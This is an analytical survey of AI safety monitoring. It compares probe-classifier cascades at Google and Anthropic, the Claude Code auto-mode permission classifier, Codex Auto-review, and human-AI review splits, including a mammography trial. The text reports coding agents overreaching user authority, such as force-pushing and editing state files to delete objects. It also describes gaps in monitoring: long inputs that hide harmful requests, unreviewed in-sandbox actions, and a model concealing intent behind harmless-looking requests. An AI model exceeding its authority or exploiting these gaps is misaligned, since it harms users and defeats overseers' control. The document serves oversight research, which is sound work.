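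Google's cascade has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score *s*:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{accept} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system would accept an input that scored 0.1, flag one that scored 0.95, and send one that scored 0.6 to the language model.

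To choose the thresholds, the researchers first send every case in a validation set to the language model. They then let the probe decide cases at the top and bottom of its ranking, continuing at whichever end adds less error per language-model call avoided. If accepting the next 100 cases at the bottom would add one error and flagging the next 100 at the top would add three, they continue at the bottom. The band of cases left for the language model can fall anywhere in the ranking, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' rule in the previous section always sends the cases nearest the median. This method can therefore suit traffic that is nearly all harmless.

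Anthropic's second stage rechecks everything above its single threshold, while Google's system flags the highest-scoring inputs without a second check. Google's approach avoids second-stage calls on obvious attacks, but it leaves the probe's highest-scoring false alarms uncorrected. In ordinary traffic it would probably avoid few calls, because few inputs would score that high.

The researchers measured performance by a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% when prompted to classify. The probe that the researchers selected had an error of 2.64% and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much.

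In the paper's main comparison, a cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. An appendix gives the figure for the same setting as about 3%. More than a third of the test items were attacks, so the share sent to Flash could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

The error bars are wide, and most overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from training. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation set, but another 100 runs might have produced a better or worse probe. They also used test results to find the best point on the curve of cost against error, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data.

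Another setting of the cascade also had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this implies that Flash did only about 2% of the computing it would have done without the probe. This comparison has the same uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matched Flash than that it was more accurate.

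### Short passages in very long inputs

The main failure Kramár and colleagues found was on long inputs. They had trained most of their probes on short prompts, but a user can paste in a whole code library. Their long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless code, with a harmful request somewhere in it.

Averaging token scores hides such a request. In the previous section's invented conversation, five dangerous tokens scored 6 each and the other 95 scored −1, so the mean was −0.65. If the same five tokens were in an input of 900,000 tokens, the mean would be −0.99996, practically the same as for a harmless input. An attention probe has the same problem, although it gives dangerous tokens more weight. The five tokens got 74% of the weight in the short conversation but would get 0.03% in the long input, because the small weights of so many harmless tokens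 add up.

The solution is to score short stretches of text separately and keep the highest score. The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token *j* and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. A window with the five dangerous tokens and five harmless ones would score about 5.9, no matter how long the rest of the input was.

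| Checker | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, using the highest single token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

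The two averaging probes do reasonably well on short inputs but miss nearly all the long attacks. The table doesn't show that long attacks are easier for the selected probe to find, because the short and long attacks are based on different requests.

Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely, because a longer input has more chances to produce a high score. Suppose a harmless window has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold. If windows were independent, a 1,000-token input would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token input about 59% of the time. This is probably why the single-token version flagged 44% of harmless long inputs. The ten-token window did much better, presumably because one stray token seldom pushes the average of a whole window over the threshold.

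Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The ten-token window was nearly as accurate without that expense. But it did not help with every change in the data. In conversations where the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks, compared with 14% for Flash.

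Anthropic's probe also looks for local evidence of harm, since it averages only over recent tokens. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers, they cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so their results don't show how the probe performs on inputs as long as Google's.

### What the second stage never sees

As in any cascade, no later stage can catch a harmful exchange that the first stage passes as harmless. Only a better first stage or a lower escalation threshold can reduce these misses.

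Lowering the threshold raises the total cost by a larger percentage when the first stage is a probe. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, escalating 20% of traffic instead of 10% would have raised the total cost by 23%. When the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing, the same change roughly doubles the total cost. An operator who wants to save more money therefore has a strong incentive to raise the threshold, but the second stage's records won't show the harmful exchanges missed as a result.

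A random audit would reveal some of them. If Anthropic ran the second stage on a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe had passed, the system would cost about 17% more. The audit would still miss anything that neither stage detects.

Whether a cascade can save this much computing without losing accuracy depends on how often the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose the second stage alone would wrongly refuse 1,000 of a million harmless exchanges, and the first stage escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges. If the stages' mistakes are unrelated, the first stage will escalate only about 55 of those 1,000, and the other 945 will get an answer. The operator can then lower the second stage's threshold to catch more harmful exchanges without exceeding the original 1,000 wrongful refusals. But if the same exchanges mislead both stages, as student questions about toxins might, the first stage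 may escalate all 1,000. The cascade would still save computing, but it would prevent no false alarms, so the operator could not lower the threshold to make up for harmful exchanges the first stage misses without exceeding 1,000 wrongful refusals.

The first stage adds to the cascade's misses only when it misses harmful exchanges that the second stage would have caught. This happens more often when the two stages' mistakes are unrelated. Anthropic combines the two stages' scores, so the probe can make up for some of the classifier's misses, but the classifier can't make up for the probe's because it never receives those exchanges.

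In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe and the large classifier ranked attacks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all three had learned from similar data. This fits the finding that adding the probe helped more than adding a second classifier. Similarly, in Google's results, sending more cases to the language model raised the error beyond a certain point, so the probe must have been right on some cases that the language model got wrong.

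The earlier Anthropic study also found that a cascade could do slightly better than its stronger stage alone, without any averaging of scores. It attributed this to the first stage removing many more false alarms than true detections. According to the study, this advantage on a fixed test set might disappear if people found it easier to write harmful prompts that the first stage would let through.

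### Later deployments

Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini products. Anthropic extended its use of probes from weapons to computer security. Cyber Security News reported that the company introduced six probes for detecting cyber misuse alongside Claude Opus 4.6.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that cover much more than earlier ones. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lists cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models adds work that would speed up the development of advanced AI. In the announcement, Anthropic calls the new classifiers an extension of earlier work but doesn't say whether a probe screens the traffic first.

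When one of these classifiers flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A false alarm means the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so Anthropic could accept many more false alarms. It set the classifiers to be cautious and says they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counts single queries in a much narrower field.

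The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had trouble evaluating the model because the classifiers refused or redirected some of their prompts. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the testers were measuring Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

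## Approving the actions of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so the review has to happen before the command runs. In its original mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user to approve each command and file change. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that people who click "approve" so often stop paying close attention.

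In auto mode, a language model makes most approval decisions. It reviews actions one at a time and judges whether each would do damage that the user has not authorised. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as an optional preview, and in August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version starts in auto mode on every plan.

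### Which actions the classifier checks

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add rules for commands they always want to allow, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let almost any program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which records every change, so they can inspect these edits later and undo them.
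3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The tiers amount to a crude estimate of an action's stakes, based only on its type. They keep routine work fast, but actions in the first two tiers go unchecked, even those that do serious damage.

The classifier runs the same language model in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it sees the same material again in the second stage and reasons in writing before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty rules, such as those against destroying data or switching off security logs, and considers whether the user asked for the action.

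When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action, and it keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. But if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier performed worse on overreaching actions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

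### What the second stage gives up

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overreaching if the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The 17% corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

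Whether this is a good trade depends on how common overreach is. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were overreaching, the first stage alone would block about 9 of them along with 850 harmless actions. The two stages together would block about 8 along with 40 harmless ones, so adding the second stage would prevent 810 false alarms but let through one more overreaching action. If 100 of the 10,000 were overreaching, adding the second stage would prevent about 800 false alarms but let through about ten more overreaching actions.

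Stopping one more dangerous action would mean accepting 810 more false alarms. Each usually requires only a retry, but it also counts toward the session's limit of twenty blocks, after which the user has to take over. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

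In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a program), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The user asked for a clean-up but never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier took the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

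These misses happen because the classifier lacks information about what the user wanted, so a better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't prevent them. The surest way to get that information is to ask the user, but auto mode is meant to avoid that interruption.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" when several jobs had similar names. Fixed rules determined which jobs, files or services the user had authorised the agent to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond its authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

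| | Unauthorised actions | Allowed anyway | Authorised actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Exempt as edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The exempt edits did harm because some files in the test projects recorded the state of working systems, such as which stored objects existed. Editing such a file represented deleting the object. Even a perfect classifier would have left 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions (36%) unblocked. Ji and colleagues point out that the agent was simply using the tools it had, not trying to avoid the check. The exemption would probably do less damage in a project that contains only source code.

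The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures. The study used one agent model on artificial tasks, and another language model judged the actions. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The test does show that the classifier is weak at judging what the user has authorised, which is also the problem behind most of Anthropic's own misses.

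### Judging a command by its text

Even when the classifier checks an action, it has to infer what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command might remove temporary files in one project and source code in another.

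The paper introducing Caper describes 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that also destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command with the network off, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper lowered the harm rate to 6.9%. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

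These runs used neither Anthropic's agent model nor its classifier model, so the real product's rates could differ. The report's value is clearer because Wu and colleagues tested the same reviewing model with and without it. The model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. A weaker reviewing model also blocked far fewer harmless twins when it had the report, but it prevented no more harm. Restoring a snapshot can't bring back data that has already left the machine, so Caper cuts off the network first.

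Anthropic has since given its classifier some information of this kind, such as a list of the project's uncommitted changes before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded each tester's choice. Auto mode later judged the same commands.

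| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they blocked only 6. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, which makes a human reviewer less useful as a backup.

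Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

However, fatigue explains little of the overall result. If every tester had done as well as those early in a session, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, still less than a fifth of the classifier's total. Most testers evidently gave the prompt little attention from the start.

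Surveys of programmers suggest a similar habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could injure people reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully.

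### Rejecting commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan is one readable item that covers many later actions. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design.

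If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of commands, so a 3% rejection rate isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right decision on each was known.

Reading a coding agent's plan can't replace checking its actions. A plan to "remove old branches" may be sensible, but the command that carries it out could delete a colleague's work.

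### How much the comparison with people shows

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers are comfortable leaving it to work alone. The study's design also favoured the classifier in several ways. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and the testers were working in one. People may well be more careful with their own files, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only about 41%.

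The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the testers presumably hadn't asked for anything like them. The session therefore contained little that the classifier could mistake for consent, so the test didn't cover its main weakness. Its miss rate was 11% in this test, compared with 17% on Anthropic's real cases and 70% on the actions it checked in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. In another test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

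The study also did not test people who see only flagged actions. Someone who gets one prompt a day, with a reason attached, might read it much more carefully than someone reading their fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line.

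Such a reviewer could matter most for the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears. The classifier misses 17% of the 52 real cases, and these actions account for about 10 of those 17 percentage points. An attentive user could stop some of them, but would have to answer about 810 prompts per 10,000 harmless actions.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A language model then graded how harmful the actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

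Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also count only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all 20 harmful ones in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. Auto mode may still have caused the real difference, but these figures can't establish that.

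For many users, the alternative to auto mode is no review at all. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. For them, a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six is an improvement. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

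### When more review makes a system less safe

If each review tires the reviewer, sending them more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, demonstrates this in a simulation with no human participants. A program gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

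$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

While the reviewer's reliability is falling, each extra review lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by 2 percentage points. If an action has a 10% chance of being dangerous and the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at that point, reviewing it stops 0.06 dangerous actions on average. But if ten dangerous actions come later in the queue, the review also reduces the expected number caught among them by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The formula for review value omits this reduction because it treats reviews as independent.

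| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed decline, so it shows what would happen if people tired in this way but isn't evidence that they do. The percentages in the table also don't carry over to ordinary work, because Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, and a reviewer of ordinary traffic would see a far smaller share.

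Results from Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on the model. The testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, but their rate fell from about 17% to 5% over 50 or more prompts, while the simulated reviewer's rate falls from 100% to 20% in 40 reviews, so the simulation starts with a much better reviewer than the study found. Fewer prompts might restore the testers' early rate of 17%, but raising it further would require people to read each prompt differently.

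### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a different rule: only actions outside its sandbox's limits need review. The sandbox restricts which files Codex can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex requests permission to go beyond these limits, a feature called Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of these inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person therefore had to handle 3 requests instead of 720.

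The reviewer approved about 99% of requests, which is higher than the 97% that Anthropic regards as a sign that people are clicking reflexively. The approval rate doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure misses, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It caught 90.3% of those involving overreach and 99.3% of those involving several kinds of attack through planted instructions. The 9.7% miss rate for overreach is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real actions.

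Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives command results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. The reviewer can therefore check where a file name or job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's products against 72 attacks through planted instructions, each repeated ten times. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate without restrictions was 19.03%. Auto-review and the sandbox together reduced that rate by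 more than two thirds, although the test doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

The main gap in Auto-review is that it does not review the 93% of actions that stay inside the sandbox. The sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but the agent can still destroy files in the project it is working on. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison partly because most of the harms in their tests would never have reached its reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without review or write a request that looks harmless. They recommend separate monitoring for that risk.

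## Sending people the cases an AI scores as uncertain or risky

Anthropic's study of planted commands did not test people who see only the cases a program picks out. Two large experiments outside software come closer to testing this. In one, people judged the statements that an AI scored as uncertain. In the other, radiologists gave a second reading to the breast X-rays that an AI rated most likely to show cancer. In neither experiment did people review AI-written text.

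### Finding where people do better than the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers calibrated these scores to match observed frequencies. Their method has three steps:

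1. Show people the AI's probability, *x*, and measure *V*(*x*), the share of statements they classify correctly at each value of *x*.
2. Compare *V*(*x*) with the AI's own accuracy, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. At a score of 0.2, for example, the AI would answer "false" and be right 80% of the time.
3. Let the AI decide wherever its accuracy is higher, and send the remaining statements to people.

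The shape of *V*(*x*) also determines how precisely to show people the score. Suppose they are right 80% of the time at scores of 0.2 and 0.8, but 62% of the time at 0.5. If the interface pooled equal numbers of statements scored 0.2 and 0.8 and showed only their average, 0.5, accuracy would fall from 80% to 62%. When the curve bends upwards like this, people are at least as accurate with the exact score as with any vaguer signal.

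In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They saw the AI's score, could search the web, and earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance to win $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). At a score of 0.5, where the AI can only guess, people were right 62% of the time, but when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI.

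It therefore made sense to send people the uncertain statements, because the AI was most often wrong on those and people improved on its answers. On the other statements, human reviewers made the results worse by overturning more right answers than wrong ones.

### What the best policy gained

In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to judge.

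| Policy | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI's score | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the exact score | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People judge everything and see one of three score levels | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without the score | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
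| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest and see the score | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

The last policy was the best. It was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people judge every statement with the AI's help, and took less than half as much of their time. Showing people the score on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing which statements to send them.

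Accuracy was 1.6 points higher than with the AI alone. For every 1,000 statements, this means about 16 more correct answers for 5.6 hours of human time, or one for every 21 minutes. Whether this is worth the reviewers' time depends on how much harm an error does. The study counted all errors equally, so an operator whose cases differ in severity would also need to estimate how serious an error would be in each case.

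People put in less effort when the AI seemed sure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement scored at 1 than on one scored at 0.5. Some of that gap probably exists because confident cases are also easier for people, so comparing people who saw the score with people who didn't gives a better measure of its effect. Those who saw it spent 7.0 seconds less on statements scored above 0.75 and 1.0 second less on those between 0.25 and 0.75. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort only slightly reduced the accuracy of what people found out for themselves. The largest loss was 2.7 points, on statements scored below 0.25.

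Participants' overconfidence in their own information did more harm than their distrust of the AI. When they said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the distrust would have added only 0.1. In an earlier study of professional radiologists, distrust of the AI was the main problem. Experts may know their own abilities better and be less open to advice, so these cut-offs may not suit professional reviewers.

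An operator might try to overcome overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's scores, for example by showing 1 whenever the true score is at least 0.75. The researchers calculate that accuracy would rise from 73.5% with honest scores to 74.7% if people took the false scores at face value, but would fall to 73.3% once people learned to discount them.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability they are told, not on how the operator chose the statements being averaged. This was nearly right, though people who judged every statement without the AI's scores did 1.6 points better than the first stage predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were slightly easier for people too.

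The figures also come from one AI, which could not search the web. A better AI would produce more scores near 0 and 1 and leave fewer statements for people. In other settings, combining people and AI may not help. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which most studies did not find that people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. It suggests that dividing the work can succeed if one side only picks out obvious cases, but warns that a case isn't obvious just because a prediction is very confident.

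### A second reading for the riskiest X-rays

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could identify which mammograms need the second reading. This differs from reviewing a chatbot's output because the items are medical images and no one is altering them to get a lower score, whereas someone attacking a chatbot might rewrite a prompt to do so.

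Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the rule for deciding how many radiologists read each examination. The program Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist reads those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists see the score throughout. For examinations scored 8 or higher, they can also switch on marks around suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. The program flags the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists are told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

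After each woman was X-rayed, a computer randomly assigned her images to this procedure or to standard double reading without AI. The women and the staff who took the X-rays didn't know the assignment, but the radiologists did. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one.

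| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval 9 to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the saving was about 970 hours.

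### How the score changed the two piles

The trial's first report, on about 80,000 women, breaks down the AI group's examinations by score.

| AI score | Readings per examination | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in this group. The 7% of examinations that scored 10, which got two readings, contained 85% of the cancers found. Their cancer rate was twelve times the group's average, and the rate in the remaining examinations was about a sixth of the average. The 490 examinations flagged as riskiest contained 136 cancers, more than half of the total.

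This is why dropping so many second readings did little harm. According to a meta-analysis that Lång and colleagues cite, a second reading normally finds an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 9% more than the first reader. If that 9% also held for the examinations scored 1 to 9, second readings of all 36,815 would have found only three or four more cancers.

The table probably makes the score look somewhat better than it was, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found. Radiologists read examinations scored 10 twice, knowing the risk was high, so they would have missed fewer cancers there. In earlier studies on old mammograms, the same software gave the top score to 87 to 90% of cancers found at screening but to only 45% of interval cancers, which appeared later. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have received only one reading.

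### The cancers that appeared later

Interval cancers are the trial's best evidence about what screening missed, because a cancer registry records them whatever the AI or the radiologist decided. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. The AI group's rate was 0.88 times the other group's (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit of 1.18 met that criterion.

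The trial could not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported a reduction, but also quoted the researchers' caution that the trial was too small to establish superiority. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the 12% fall nonsignificant, though its expert panel thinks the trial confirms a role for AI in screening.

Many interval cancers show no visible signs on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. If that share applied in Sweden, even perfect reading would have prevented only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the standard group.

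The increase in sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, is statistically significant, but about two thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a drop in interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by about 11. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval would mean only about 33 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never caused illness.

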